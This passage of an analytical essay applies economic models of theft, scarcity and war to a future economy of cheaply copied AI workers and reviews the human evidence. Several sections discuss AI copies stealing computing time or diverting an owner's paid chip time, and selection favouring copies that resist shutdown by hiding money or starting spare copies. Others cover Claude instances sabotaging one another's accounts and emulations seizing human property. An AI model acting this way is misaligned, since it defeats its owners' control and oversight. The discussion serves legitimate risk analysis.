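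In the theory of Dal Bó and Dal Bó, a society can get richer and suffer more theft, because a boom in an industry that uses a lot of capital and few workers raises the value of what there is to steal by more than it raises wages. A boom in an industry that uses many workers does the opposite. In Restrepo's forecast, people's total wages end up higher than today but labour's share of income goes to zero, so AI could still make seizure more attractive.

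All of this is true only if stealing uses more labour, relative to capital, than the rest of the economy does. Breaking into computers probably does, because it takes skilled work and little equipment. An attack with missiles and drones may not, in which case cheap labour lowers its cost only a little.

### Taking things that war breaks

In the formula, the damage ρ and the fraction λ of the loser's property that the winner can take and use both depend on what the sides are fighting over. λ is low for an asset that is worth much less to anyone but its present owner, a property economists call asset specificity.

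Land is easy to fight over because a field can grow another harvest after an army burns one, and a new owner can farm it. Factories and long supply chains are easy to disrupt, so Acemoglu and colleagues expect less conflict over them. Skill is hard to take by force, and in the 2017 paper they add that skilled people can leave the country when fighting starts.

Damage alone is a weak deterrent to people with very little to lose. In the crowded economy, the landless group gains from war unless war destroys more than about 82 per cent of output. Specificity deters them only when captured assets are nearly worthless to the captor, since they gain from war as long as the winner can keep more than about 7 per cent of the loser's land.

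Data centres may come close. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that the water used to put out fires did further damage. Six months later the Bahrain sites were still effectively offline, and AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones. By then, most customers had moved their work to other regions.

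An invader who captured a working data centre would not capture its customers, who could leave as quickly as skilled people can, and perhaps faster. The owner could also run the same AI model on chips elsewhere. During a chip shortage that would be harder to do, so the captured site would be worth more.

The Bahrain case is weak evidence of how often anyone would try to capture a data centre, because Iran was not trying to capture one. Its Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. An attacker who only wants to deprive an enemy of computing power benefits from damaging a data centre, so specificity gives the data centre no protection against that kind of attack.

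Chips are probably better loot than the buildings around them, because they are small and valuable and a thief could use them anywhere with power and cooling. But they lose value as newer chips appear, whereas a captured field is worth about as much in twenty years. A chip factory would be poor loot, since it relies on specialised suppliers in many countries who could refuse to serve a new owner.

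As targets for conquest, power plants fall somewhere between farmland and factories. The river, windy ridge or gas field that supplies the energy survives a war, but the turbines and transmission lines may not. If energy sites turn out to be the lasting bottleneck for AI, the prize for conquest will be more like land than today's data centres are, and a conqueror with money to rebuild could collect rent for decades.

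Intruders who take over machines through the network avoid most of these losses. They break nothing, so ρ is close to zero, and they can use the computing power until the owner notices and shuts them out. When damage is this low, a landless group has reason to seize even in the Cobb-Douglas economy. Where hardware earns most of the income, the formula therefore implies a stronger incentive to steal computing time than to seize a data centre by force.

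## The choice between fighting and starving

The land calculations treat a poor worker as someone with little pay to lose. Hunger could cause fighting more directly, because a person who will starve without more food may fight at almost any odds. Jack Hirshleifer wrote that when Malthusian pressure lowers incomes, "it comes to a choice between fighting and starving". *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition* (Grossman and Mendoza, 2002) says that he never put that choice into a model, and that the common-sense claim that scarcity leads to fighting is surprisingly hard to derive.

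Suppose families around a lake divide their time between catching fish and stealing fish from one another. If the stock of fish halves, an hour of fishing brings in half as much, and so does an hour of stealing, because the neighbours have half as many fish to steal. Stealing is no more rewarding relative to fishing than before, so the families have no reason to divide their time differently.

Allowing for rest doesn't settle the question. A smaller catch makes work less rewarding, which is a reason to rest more, but it also makes the families poorer, which is a reason to rest less. Under common textbook assumptions, the two effects cancel exactly. In some models, scarcity even leads people to seize less, because there is less to take.

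### Order without a ruler

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995), anarchy means an arrangement where rivals take and hold resources by their own efforts, with no higher authority to control them. Examples include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals fighting over females. Each party divides its effort between producing and fighting. Hirshleifer thinks this order can be stable but fragile.

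To say when it breaks down, he needs a rule for how fighting effort turns into victory, which economists call a contest-success function. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, give the most common version:

chance that A wins = Aᵐ ÷ (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

Here A and B are the amounts of effort, or weapons, that the two sides put into the fight, and m is the fight's decisiveness. A side with twice as many weapons as its opponent wins 59 per cent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 per cent if m is 1 and 80 per cent if m is 2. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no estimate of such a function from real conflicts, so any value of m is a guess. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) point out in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that the same formula can describe lawsuits and lobbying.

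In Hirshleifer's model, anarchy lasts only if fighting is not too decisive. Suppose A starts with four times as much as B, both always put the same fraction of their resources into fighting, and each fight divides the resources in proportion to the chances of winning. If m, the decisiveness of fighting, is 0.5, A has twice as much as B after the first fight and 1.4 times as much after the second, so the gap keeps closing. If m is 2, A has 16 times as much after the first fight and 256 times as much after the second, and anarchy has turned into rule by A.

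Decisiveness might be high among programs, because an agent that locks its rivals out of a shared computer gets the whole machine. The Claude instances in Anthropic's experiment partly did this when they disabled one another's accounts.

Hirshleifer also requires incomes to stay above a viability minimum, the least that a party needs to survive. Malthusian growth threatens this requirement because newcomers keep arriving as long as incomes are above the minimum.

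### When newcomers keep arriving

Eggert and Kolmar (2004), in *Contests with Size Effects*, extend Hirshleifer's work to ask how the number of rivals affects fighting. In one of their cases, everything that people produce goes into a common pool, and they then fight over the pool:

share of time spent fighting = m(n − 1) ÷ (1 + m(n − 1))

Fighting rises with the number of people, n, because a producer does all of an hour's work but ends up with only 1/n of what it yields.

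Suppose a piece of land would yield 90 units of food if nobody fought, however many people farmed it, and that m is 0.5.

| People | Time spent fighting | Food produced | Food per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 50% | 45 | 15 |
| 5 | 67% | 30 | 6 |
| 9 | 80% | 18 | 2 |

If a person needs 2 units to live, newcomers arrive until there are nine people, who spend four fifths of their time fighting. At peace, the same land could feed 45 people at 2 units each. If a rule kept the number at three, each would have 15 units and spend half the time fighting, so Malthusian growth increases fighting here. It also means that a slightly bad harvest takes all nine below the minimum.

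But they fight because there are many of them, not because they are hungry. Land that could yield only 30 units would support five people at 2 units each. Those five would be just as poor as the nine, but would spend 67 per cent of their time fighting instead of 80 per cent.

The amount of fighting also depends on whether income goes into a common pool. Eggert and Kolmar also consider people who have a secure alternative to fighting, such as income that nobody can take. If the prize is worth $100 and m is again 0.5, two rivals each give up $12.50 of secure income to compete for it, and ten rivals each give up $4.50. The total rises from $25 to $45 and stays below $50 however many rivals join. An AI worker whose customers pay on delivery is closer to this case. Low pay still has some effect, because a worker on a lower wage has to spend more hours fighting to give up the same $4.50.

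Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, objects that Hirshleifer leaves out peaceful anarchy. People without a government often agree on rules and arbitrators to avoid the losses from fighting. Medieval merchants ran their own courts, and when John of Homing sold herring that turned out to be partly rotten, he compensated the buyer because other merchants would have stopped dealing with him if he hadn't. That threat would be weaker in a Malthusian economy, where the owner of an AI worker makes almost no profit on each job and so loses little if a customer leaves.

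### Adding survival to the model

Grossman and Mendoza, with the decline of Easter Island in mind, looked for a model in which scarcity does cause seizure, and found one by making survival depend on consumption. In the simplest version, resources arrive each period in a common pool, and people divide their time between grabbing a share and leisure. Each person's share of the pool equals their share of the total time spent grabbing, which is a contest with m equal to 1. Below a starvation level of consumption, a person has no chance of living to the next period. Above it, the chance rises with consumption, steeply at first and then more gently.

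In a large population, each person then spends this fraction of their time on seizure:

R = min{[α + q′(E)E(v − x)]/γ, 1}

- R is the fraction of time spent on seizure, and the "min" keeps it from going above 1.
- E is the amount of resources per person.
- q′(E) is the amount that one more unit of resources adds to the chance of survival.
- v is the value a person puts on being alive next period and x the value they put on being dead, so v − x is what they stand to lose by dying.
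- α is the weight a person puts on consumption now, and γ is the value of a whole period of leisure.

The formula describes the point where the gain from grabbing harder equals the loss, which is where people stop. Someone who grabs 1 per cent harder gets about 1 per cent more resources. This adds 0.01 × α to present enjoyment and 0.01 × q′(E)E to the chance of survival, and each unit of that chance is worth v − x. The loss is 0.01 × R × γ in leisure.

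Poverty affects q′(E)E in two ways. An hour of grabbing yields less when the pool is small, but each unit matters more to someone close to starving. Grossman and Mendoza assume that the second effect is stronger, except perhaps for people whose chance of survival would barely rise if they had more food. The result depends on this assumption. If consumption had no effect on survival, R would equal α/γ for both rich and poor.

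For an invented example, suppose people starve at 9 units or less, and that above this the chance of survival is 0.8 × √(1 − 9/E). Let α be 1 and γ be 10. If everyone gets 25 units in every period, the chance of survival is 64 per cent, q′(E)E is 0.18, and v − x works out at 22.6. So

R = (1 + 0.18 × 22.6) ÷ 10 = 0.51

People spend about half their time on seizure, and each ends up with 25 units, the same as if they had all agreed not to grab.

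### Temporary and permanent scarcity

Suppose that resources drop to 15 units for one period. The future is as good as before, so v − x is still 22.6, but q′(E)E rises to 0.38, and people spend 96 per cent of their time on seizure. If the drop is permanent, survival is worth less because survivors must live on 15 units for good, so v − x falls to 13.4 and R is only 0.61.

| Resources per person | Chance of survival | Seizure if the shortage is temporary | Seizure if it is permanent |
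|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (no shortage) | 64% | 51% | 51% |
| 15 | 51% | 96% | 61% |
| 12 | 40% | 100% | 67% |
| 9.1 | 8% | 100% | 100% |

Grossman and Mendoza prove that this pattern holds in general. Both kinds of scarcity increase seizure, but temporary scarcity increases it more. Under permanent scarcity, people spend all their time on seizure only when they are very close to starving, within about 1 per cent of the starvation level in this example.

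The same reasoning leads to what they call the paradox of anticipated abundance. If people expect to be rich later, they have more to lose by dying now, so they fight harder for the resources available today. Suppose people who live on 12 units learn that times will improve, which raises v − x by 4, from 9.6 to 13.6. They increase the time they spend on seizure from 67 to 91 per cent and lose leisure worth 2.4. The better future is worth only 1.6 to them, because they have a 40 per cent chance of seeing it, so the news leaves them all worse off. People with 25 units would gain from the same news, since they are likely to survive and would increase their time on seizure much less.

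### Which case a Malthusian economy resembles

Scarcity is permanent in a settled Malthusian economy. Population grows to absorb any extra resources, so nobody can expect to become richer. Grossman and Mendoza show that the paradox can't occur when resources per person stay constant.

They also point out that Malthusian subsistence, the average consumption at which births equal deaths, can be well above the starvation level. In the example, a population that has 36 children per 100 people in each period settles at an average consumption of 25 units, where 36 of every 100 people die. With 60 children per 100 it settles at 12 units, and people spend 67 per cent of their time on seizure instead of 51 per cent. Late marriage, one of Malthus's preventive checks, would therefore reduce seizure as well as poverty.

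Copying narrows the gap between the two levels, because a copy that earns only its running cost has nothing to spare. AI workers would always be barely able to survive, which is where the model predicts the most seizure. But this prediction applies only to workers who care whether they survive. For a copy that doesn't, v − x is zero, and poverty has no effect on R. Its owner hardly cares either, since a copy is so cheap to replace.

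The years before such an economy settles down look more like a temporary shortage. While chips are scarce, an agent that wanted to keep running and expected computing to be plentiful in a few years would have a strong reason to grab computing time.

### What happens when there is no leisure

In the version described so far, all the extra time for seizure comes out of leisure. Grossman and Mendoza also work out a version in which people have to turn resources into goods by working. They use a Cobb-Douglas rule in which labour has the exponent β and resources the exponent 1 − β:

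time spent on seizure = (1 − β) × R

time spent on production = β × R

R has the same form as before, except that consumption replaces E in the survival term. Poorer people therefore steal more and work more, but the ratio of stealing to work stays the same.

An AI worker that runs day and night has no leisure to give up. In the model, this keeps R at 1 however rich or poor the worker is, so it always spends the fraction 1 − β of its time on seizure. That fraction is also the resources' share of income, which decided whether war was worthwhile in the land example. For workers that never rest, adding the fear of starvation changes nothing, and scarcity affects seizure only if it raises that share. This weakens the case for applying the model to software, even software that wants to survive.

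In Grossman and Mendoza's model, "seizure" covers everything from a peaceful scramble to a violent struggle. They note that people would fight less if fighting made them more likely to die. The model is therefore better support for the claim that hungry people seize more than for the claim that they kill more.

### Conflict and recovery

Maxwell and Reuveny (2000), in *Resource Scarcity and Conflict in Developing Countries*, study what happens after fighting starts. They assume that scarcity triggers conflict, so their model is not evidence that it does.

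People in the model live off a renewable resource, as a fishing village does. When resources per head fall too low, fighting breaks out. It takes people away from harvesting and kills some of them, so the resource grows back and fewer people share it. Peace returns once there is enough per head, but the population can then grow until the next conflict. These cycles eventually end. An earlier version, *Resource Scarcity and Conflict* (Maxwell and Reuveny, 1998), called conflict nature's way of protecting the resource from people.

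Fighting can also destroy the resource, for instance by burning a forest. If it destroys enough, the shortage gets worse and the whole system may head towards collapse.

In *Conflict and Renewable Resources*, Reuveny and Maxwell (2001) bring the idea into Hirshleifer's framework. Two rival groups depend on the same resource and choose in each period how to divide their members' effort. *The Dynamics of Continuing Conflict* uses a similar model and describes alternating periods of heavy and light conflict. Because scarcity leads to fighting and fighting changes scarcity, Maxwell and Reuveny warn that a statistical study has to estimate both effects together.

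A fishery can recover after a war because the human population grows back slowly. Owners of AI workers would replace deleted copies at once, so sabotage would not relieve a shortage of computing for long. Bombing data centres would reduce the number of copies for much longer, but it would also destroy the scarce hardware, much as burning a forest destroys scarce wood.

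## Who would be able and willing to fight

The formulas for land and fishing assume that anyone who wants to fight is able to. A farmer who needs every hour in the field to feed himself isn't, and neither is an AI copy that spends all its earnings on the chips and power it needs to run.

### What is left over for force

*Anti-Malthus* (Levine and Modica, 2013) describes two hypothetical neighbouring societies. In one, farmers have as many children as the land will feed. In the other, couples must own property before they marry, so the population is smaller and produces far more than it needs. If the rich society invades, the poor one can hardly resist, because a farmer who leaves the field to fight will starve.

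Levine and Modica think free resources decide such contests. Free resources are the output left after a society has paid for its workers' subsistence, any extra pay that keeps them working, and other claims such as welfare payments and the luxuries of its elite. The total matters more than the amount per person. Singapore is richer per head than China, but Singapore would be much easier to conquer than Shanghai.

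The model divides the world into many identical plots of land. The people on each plot settle into an arrangement that nobody gains by abandoning alone (a Nash equilibrium). Plots that are willing to ally form a society, whose strength is the total that its plots spend on force. A society is fairly likely to lose a plot if a rival that wants to expand is at least as strong, and very unlikely to lose one if all its rivals are much weaker. The lost plot goes through turmoil before its people settle into a new arrangement. If they don't join their strong neighbour, that neighbour will probably disrupt them again, so the strong society grows.

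Levine and Modica prove that if there are enough plots of land, a single society controls the world most of the time. It is the society with the most strength per plot among those that try to expand. Societies that don't try to expand lose out even if they are stronger, because they never win back the land they lose. A ruler who spends surplus resources on palaces is also less likely to last than one who spends them on soldiers.

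The model also predicts population size. If z people produce Y(z) and each needs B to live, then

free resources = Y(z) − B × z

The surplus left after everyone has eaten is largest when one more person adds exactly B, the amount he eats, to output. Up to that point, each newcomer adds more than he eats, so the surplus grows. The winning population is therefore larger than the one that makes each person richest, but too small to bring everybody down to subsistence.

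A Malthusian economy of AI workers sounds like the losing side, but it has exactly the winning population. Owners add copies until one more earns only its running cost, which is the same condition. With the square-root rule from the earlier example and a running cost of $2 an hour, the totals per hour are:

| Copies | Output | Running costs | Free resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $2,000 | $98,000 |
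| 100,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 625,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,250,000 |
| 2,500,000 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $0 |

The starving farmers' situation matches the last row, where the average worker produces only enough to live on. Owners would never run that many copies, because most of the copies would lose money. Owners would stop at 625,000 copies, and whoever owns the land and energy sites would collect $1.25 million an hour in rent. No other number of copies would leave as much to spend on force, although the copies would have nothing to spare.

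Poor peasants have supported powerful armies in the same way. Levine and Modica criticize a much-cited study of peasants in Languedoc, in southern France, for leaving out the nobles and the region's large payments to the king. France was at war almost continually in that period, so it must have had a substantial surplus.

Paying AI workers well would weaken a society militarily. If a country licensed only 100,000 copies, it would have $800,000 an hour left over, 36 per cent less than a rival without limits. If the licence holders, or the copies themselves, kept the extra $3 an hour that each copy earned and spent it on other things, only $500,000 would be left. A country would therefore have a military reason, as well as a commercial one, not to protect its AI workers from poverty.

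The model explains who wins conflicts, not how often they happen. It assumes that societies clash, and it predicts almost no conflict once one society holds all the land. Levine and Modica also accept that a single measure of strength can't explain all of history. For example, the sea protected Britain, and Britain kept backing the weaker side in continental Europe so that no single power could take over. The sea is much less of a barrier to an attack over a computer network.

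### Could AI workers save up?

AI workers might build up funds of their own if they earned slightly more than they cost. An online exchange about this began with *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes on the idea that people could slowly lose control of society without any AI trying to take it. The notes argue that people would stay rich because they own the capital. If AIs did earn wages, copying could push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left.

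A critic asked why it would matter whether AIs were poor, since monkeys would be no safer from humans if humans multiplied until they lived at subsistence. The other side replied that poor AIs would spend all their income on renting computers and save nothing, so their wants would have little influence on what the economy produced. The critic answered that by the same reasoning no company could ever grow, because competition pushes revenue down to expenses. Yet some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain lasting advantages, and some AIs could do the same. The other side agreed that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to subsistence, but expected them to get close.

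Being close to the limit matters less if copies pool their money. Suppose copies earn 10 per cent more than their running cost, which Hanson apparently guessed was typical. The market in the example would support about 517,000 copies at $2.20 an hour. A copy that worked day and night would save $1,752 a year, enough to run for five weeks without a customer. Together the copies would save about $0.9 billion a year. That could pay for a serious attack, although landowners would collect about $10 billion a year in rent.

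A comment on *wages under superintelligence* gives a reason to expect AIs to save some of their earnings. An AI that spends everything it earns on renting a machine will lose the machine the first time the rent rises or its earnings fall. So the AIs that last would tend to be those with savings, if the law and their owners ever allow them to save.

Stealing computing time is an exception, because it needs almost no savings. A farmer who goes raiding may lose a harvest before he gains anything, whereas a copy that breaks into a server can use it at once. An agent could also divert chip time that its owner has already paid for to its own ends. A lack of spare resources therefore limits hacking much less than it limits physical force, which takes drones, vehicles and people or robots to maintain them.

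### What a copy has to lose

In Grossman and Mendoza's model, scarcity leads people to seize more only because they fear death, and a copied AI worker may have much less reason to fear death than a person does.

Backups make death less final. Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* that emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, so one that was deleted and then restored would lose only a few minutes of memory. An owner who shuts down an AI agent today can keep its files and start it again later.

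An emulation that ran out of work could also slow down, which a starving farmer can't do. Hanson thinks the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range. If it costs $2 an hour at human speed, running it at a thousandth of that speed costs about $17.50 a year. Slow emulations would also have a strong interest in peace, because their survival would depend on the society hosting them staying stable. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that emulations might dominate for only a year or two, and that retired ones would care greatly about what came next.

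Evolution gave humans a fear of death, but an AI model has only the aims its training produced, and these need not include its own survival. Its owner can also switch it off as soon as it stops covering its costs, so it may never go through the prolonged poverty that can make people desperate. This safeguard works only while the owner controls the machine.

The summary of Hanson's chapter on conflict reads, "Poorer ems suggest more war but older ems suggest less" (an em is an emulation). He expects most emulations to have the minds of people aged 50 or more, because productivity peaks late. Older people, he says, prefer peace to excitement and commit fewer crimes. He thinks emulations' big cities would mean fewer small wars but more big ones. He adds that emulations need not fear death in war but would still fear the destruction.

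These are guesses based on human patterns, and neither the age effect nor the poverty effect applies well to today's AI. A language model doesn't grow calmer with age, and Hanson himself says a poor emulation need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, which cause much of the hardship of human poverty.

### Copies that share a goal

Copies may care more about one another, or about a common project, than about themselves. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member would accept deletion for the group's sake.

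He thinks competition would favour such groups. An owner could save an emulation's state when it was rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, but only if the copies don't resist deletion. Owners could also try thousands of training methods on thousands of copies and keep only the copies that did best. Once wages had fallen to running cost, even a modest advantage would let these workers outbid the others for hardware, and workers who minded dying could no longer pay for the hardware they needed to run.

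Poverty would then no longer drive individual copies to violence, but large wars could become easier to start. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism would see it as similar to everyday deletion, because it could quickly replace its members on hardware built with the spoils of war. Rulers could also fill an army, police force and bureaucracy with copies of one trusted mind, and keep replacing them with fresh copies so that their loyalties never drifted.

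The same trustworthiness could help keep the peace. Rival states could send joint teams of copies to inspect each other's territory for treaty violations. Regularly restoring the inspectors to an earlier saved state would stop them from carrying military secrets home.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that organisms and people often share values in small groups but rarely in large ones. He added that keeping copies identical would slow innovation, because copies that adapt to different jobs become different minds. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay to keep running. Such agreements would favour minds that accept these terms peacefully, but Hanson thinks this acceptance would take much less than devotion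 to a superorganism.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects smaller alliances called clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. The thousand most productive clans would earn most of the wages. Clan members would trust one another more than family members do, and each clan would borrow, take legal responsibility and act in politics as a unit. A clan could therefore pool the savings that are useless to a single copy.

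It is doubtful that copies of today's models would behave like a clan. The Claude instances that sabotaged one another in Anthropic's experiment were the same model, but they had different instructions. Copies that share a single aim might cooperate much better, and a superorganism would need millions of copies to cooperate that way.

### Why the will to survive might return

Selection could undo much of this reassurance. Suppose that one copy in a million has a slight tendency to keep itself running, perhaps by hiding some money or starting a spare copy on another machine. If this tendency makes such copies multiply 10 per cent faster each month than the rest, they will make up half the population after about 12 years, even if nobody wants that result.

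For now, owners decide which models to run, and they have no reason to choose one that resists being shut down. They will probably favour models that earn money and cause no trouble, though they might not notice the resistance if the model also did better work. Models that resist shutdown are more likely to become common if agents gain control over their own copying, because the kinds that spread best would then multiply whether or not they were useful to anybody.

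Shulman argues that in a Malthusian economy, any real gain in productivity would let a superorganism expand enormously, while falling behind could push it below subsistence. This competition would pressure owners or superorganisms to adopt software changes that raised output but also raised the risk of insanity or altered values.

A superorganism's members may not mind being deleted but still care whether their kind continues. If the superorganism lost its technical lead, it might soon be unable to afford hardware for any of its copies. It would then have a motive to fight much like a starving person's, along with pooled funds and soldiers who didn't mind dying. If so, the poverty of a whole lineage would be more dangerous than the poverty of one worker, though this is an untested inference from Shulman's argument.

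### Caplan's objection

In his Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, Caplan warns that emulations might seize humanity's property, mostly because of their speed. As he reads the book, they would think so much faster than people that they would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing the property, he calculates, the chance of a seizure would be around 40 per cent per human year.

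Caplan's figure requires about 100 generations. If generations are 25 years long and emulations run at a thousand times human speed, only 40 fit into a year, which lowers the risk to about 18 per cent, still very high. The calculation also treats the risk in each generation as independent. If peace depends on something lasting, such as humans and emulations keeping their money in the same banks, then forty peaceful generations would be good evidence that the next one would be peaceful too. However, Caplan argues in a shorter Econlib post that the risk would probably rise as emulations developed a separate identity and social life.

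Well-paid emulations could also come to see humans as outsiders, so this argument does not depend on poverty. But low pay would make seizing human wealth more tempting. Humans would be a small minority who did no work and owned most of the wealth, much like the landowners in the crowded economy.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. The hope rests on shared institutions. Today's workers don't kill retired people and take their savings, partly because doing so would endanger the legal and financial systems that everyone uses, and partly because they know and care about retired people. Emulations would also have their own retirees to protect. But he said that even if humans survived the year or two of the emulation era, he could say little about what might follow.

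In a second round on Econlib (2016), Caplan complained that this did not answer him. He argued that if his arithmetic was right, humans would probably be gone a year into Hanson's future, and he asked Hanson to say where it was wrong. Part of their disagreement was about values. According to another Econlib (2016) post, Hanson rated reaching the emulation stage at 5 on a 0-to-10 scale, and rated human extinction a year later at 4.9.

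Caplan himself doesn't expect a revolt. He thinks people would choose to copy humble workaholics who were happy to serve, and that such emulations would leave humans in charge. According to *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he reasons that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. Hanson found no good reason to expect emulations so docile that they lacked human personalities. In a comment on Caplan's review, he also pointed out that control is often weaker than it looks, as it is for people who own shares in a big company.

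For AI models, the answer depends on whether developers succeed in training them to be the willing workers that Caplan imagines. The danger he sees in their numbers and speed largely disappears if the training works, but if it fails, their speed would multiply the opportunities for things to go wrong, as he says.

### Where the ability to fight would end up

Cheap copying would leave AI workers poorly placed to fight on their own behalf. They could steal computing time, but they would have little money for physical force and might not mind being switched off. People who lose their jobs to AI would have a stronger motive, since they can starve, but they too would have few resources and would depend on dividends, charity or public support.

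That support would weaken a state. Levine and Modica subtract welfare payments from free resources, so a government that spent $500,000 of the $1.25 million an hour feeding its citizens would have $750,000 left, less than the country that licensed only 100,000 copies. A rival that let its people go hungry would have more to spend on weapons. A government that no longer needed its citizens as workers or soldiers would also have less reason to keep them fed.

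The owners of scarce sites gain the most from copying and would have the money to fight, though they might prefer to spend it on luxuries such as jewellery. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* predicts that the few dozen people in control of the leading states and AI companies will be able to coordinate when competition threatens them all, particularly if they have honest AI advisers. The notes are about people losing control to AI, not war, but the same reasoning could apply to a small group of very rich people facing a war that would damage what they own.

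Most owners also live under a government that taxes them and has a much larger army than they do, so the rent would pay for force mainly through the state. The danger from states therefore grows more than the danger from other fighters when AI workers become poor. The whole rent in the example would pay the running costs of another 625,000 copies, as many as do all the productive work, if hardware for them cost the same. A government that took a fifth of the rent in tax could run 125,000 copies day and night to plan attacks, break into networks and fly drones, without lowering any worker's wage.

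## What population pressure has done to human conflict

The formulas show only that crowding could make seizure worthwhile. Economists and political scientists have looked for this effect in human populations, and it is harder to find than one might expect. Even if crowded countries had more wars than sparsely populated ones, that would prove little about whether crowding causes war. War itself changes population by killing people and driving others abroad, and a bad government can cause both war and famine.

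### The medical advances of the 1940s

Acemoglu and colleagues, whose model the land calculations use, needed a surge in population that politics had not caused. They chose the 1940s, when penicillin, the insecticide DDT and international health campaigns cut deaths from infectious disease in much of the world. A few industrialised countries developed most of the remedies, and populations then grew most where disease had been worst.

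To measure this, they added up each country's 1940 death rates from 13 diseases, of which malaria, pneumonia and tuberculosis matter most. Once the world had a remedy for a disease, they set its death rate to zero in every country, regardless of how well the local government had used the remedy. They call the total predicted mortality, and in the average country it fell by 469 deaths a year per 100,000 people between 1940 and 1980. Economists call a measure like this an instrument, and it works only if its sole effect on conflict is through population.

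A fall of that size raised a country's population by about 45 per cent, roughly half of the growth that actually took place. Acemoglu and colleagues then used only this part of the growth to estimate the effect on civil war, which they define as fighting between a government and an organised opponent with at least 1,000 battle deaths:

change in the fraction of a decade spent in civil war = 0.617 × change in log population + a trend shared by all countries

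The typical population almost doubled, a rise of 0.676 in its natural logarithm. Multiplying that by 0.617 and by ten years gives 4.2 more years of civil war in the 1980s than in the 1940s. The 2017 working paper and the 2020 article give the same figure.

The estimate makes more sense as a comparison between countries than as a description of the average country. If one country's population grew 10 per cent more than another's, it could expect about 0.6 more years of civil war in the decade, with a margin of error of about 0.2 to 1. The average country spent 0.7 years of the 1940s in civil war and 1.2 years of the 1980s, so if population growth added 4.2 years, other changes must have taken away 3.7. A country whose population didn't grow would then have spent a negative number of years at war, which is impossible.

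The raw figures show a similar but less dramatic pattern. In the half of the sample where predicted mortality fell most, average time spent in civil war rose from 0.98 years in the 1940s to 2.09 years in the 1980s. In the other half, it fell from 0.44 to 0.25 years.

The sample has 65 countries, and only about 50 have complete data. Acemoglu and colleagues list just five African countries: Algeria, Egypt, Morocco, South Africa and Tunisia. Most countries south of the Sahara have no reliable records of what people died of in the 1940s, so the study leaves out much of the region where civil war has been most common since.

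Within these limits, the result passed many checks. Between 1900 and 1940, countries where mortality was about to fall a lot had not been growing faster or becoming more violent than other countries. The results were similar with two other lists of conflicts, one of which counts any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. Larger populations reach a fixed number of deaths more easily, so Acemoglu and colleagues also measured battle deaths relative to population, which also rose.

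They then asked whether the pattern looked Malthusian. Turning their estimates into the effect of a 10 per cent rise in population gives:

| What they counted | Extra years of conflict per decade |
|---|---|
| All civil wars | 0.59 |
| Armed conflicts over natural resources | 0.87 |
| Other armed conflicts | 0.09 |
| Civil wars, densely populated countries | 0.89 |
| Civil wars, sparsely populated countries | 0.31 |
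| Civil wars where income per person grew slowly | 0.59 |
| Civil wars where income per person grew quickly | 0.02 |

The extra fighting was over resources and happened where incomes lagged. The figures for slow and fast income growth are less convincing than they look, because civil war can itself hold back income.

In Hanson's growth model, output per head in an economy of copied AI workers falls if the copies count as part of the population but rises very fast if only people are counted. Since people and their governments are more likely to do the fighting, the figure that counts only people may be the better guide to the risk of violence, provided the gains reach them.

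### A second look at the same countries

In a chapter of *Economic and Demographic Development*, Überfuhr's 2022 doctoral thesis at Munich, Überfuhr and David Kreitmeir rebuild the instrument. They corrected errors in the old death records and separated the figures for whole countries from those for towns, where disease rates could be quite different. When they use only country-wide figures, the instrument accounts for about 31 per cent of population growth. The estimated effect on civil war barely changes, at 0.587 instead of 0.617, but its margin of error now includes zero. When they include town figures, the effect remains clear.

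Their other, more serious objection is that many countries had already gone through the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow, so that population growth speeds up and then slows. Überfuhr and Kreitmeir treat a country as past the transition in 1940 if it had a life expectancy above 50, a lasting decline in births and fewer than 30 births a year per 1,000 people. By that test, 26 countries were past it and 25 were not. By 1980, populations had grown to about 1.4 times their 1940 size in the first group and about 2.7 times in the second.

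With a separate trend for each group, predicted mortality no longer helps to explain which countries grew faster. Among the countries past the transition, those with larger falls in mortality grew more slowly, if anything. The two groups also grew at different rates between 1900 and 1940, before the new medicines arrived. Überfuhr concludes that this method can't identify an effect of population on conflict.

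If he is right, the original study mostly compared countries past the transition with countries that weren't. The first group also tended to be richer, and much else that happened to the second group after 1940 could have led to civil wars. Acemoglu and colleagues had tried to deal with this by dropping the rich countries and by letting trends vary with initial income, and their estimate got larger. But the new objection also holds among poor and middle-income countries. It makes the best cross-country evidence that population growth leads to conflict much weaker than it seemed, though it doesn't show that population growth is harmless.

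### Malaria and protest in Mexico

The evidence from Mexico avoids this problem because it compares places within one country. Malaria caused 24 per cent of deaths in Tabasco in 1940, and no more than 1 per cent in several other states. By 1948 health workers were spraying DDT across the country. Recorded malaria cases fell from 41,000 in 1955 to 4,000 in 1960.

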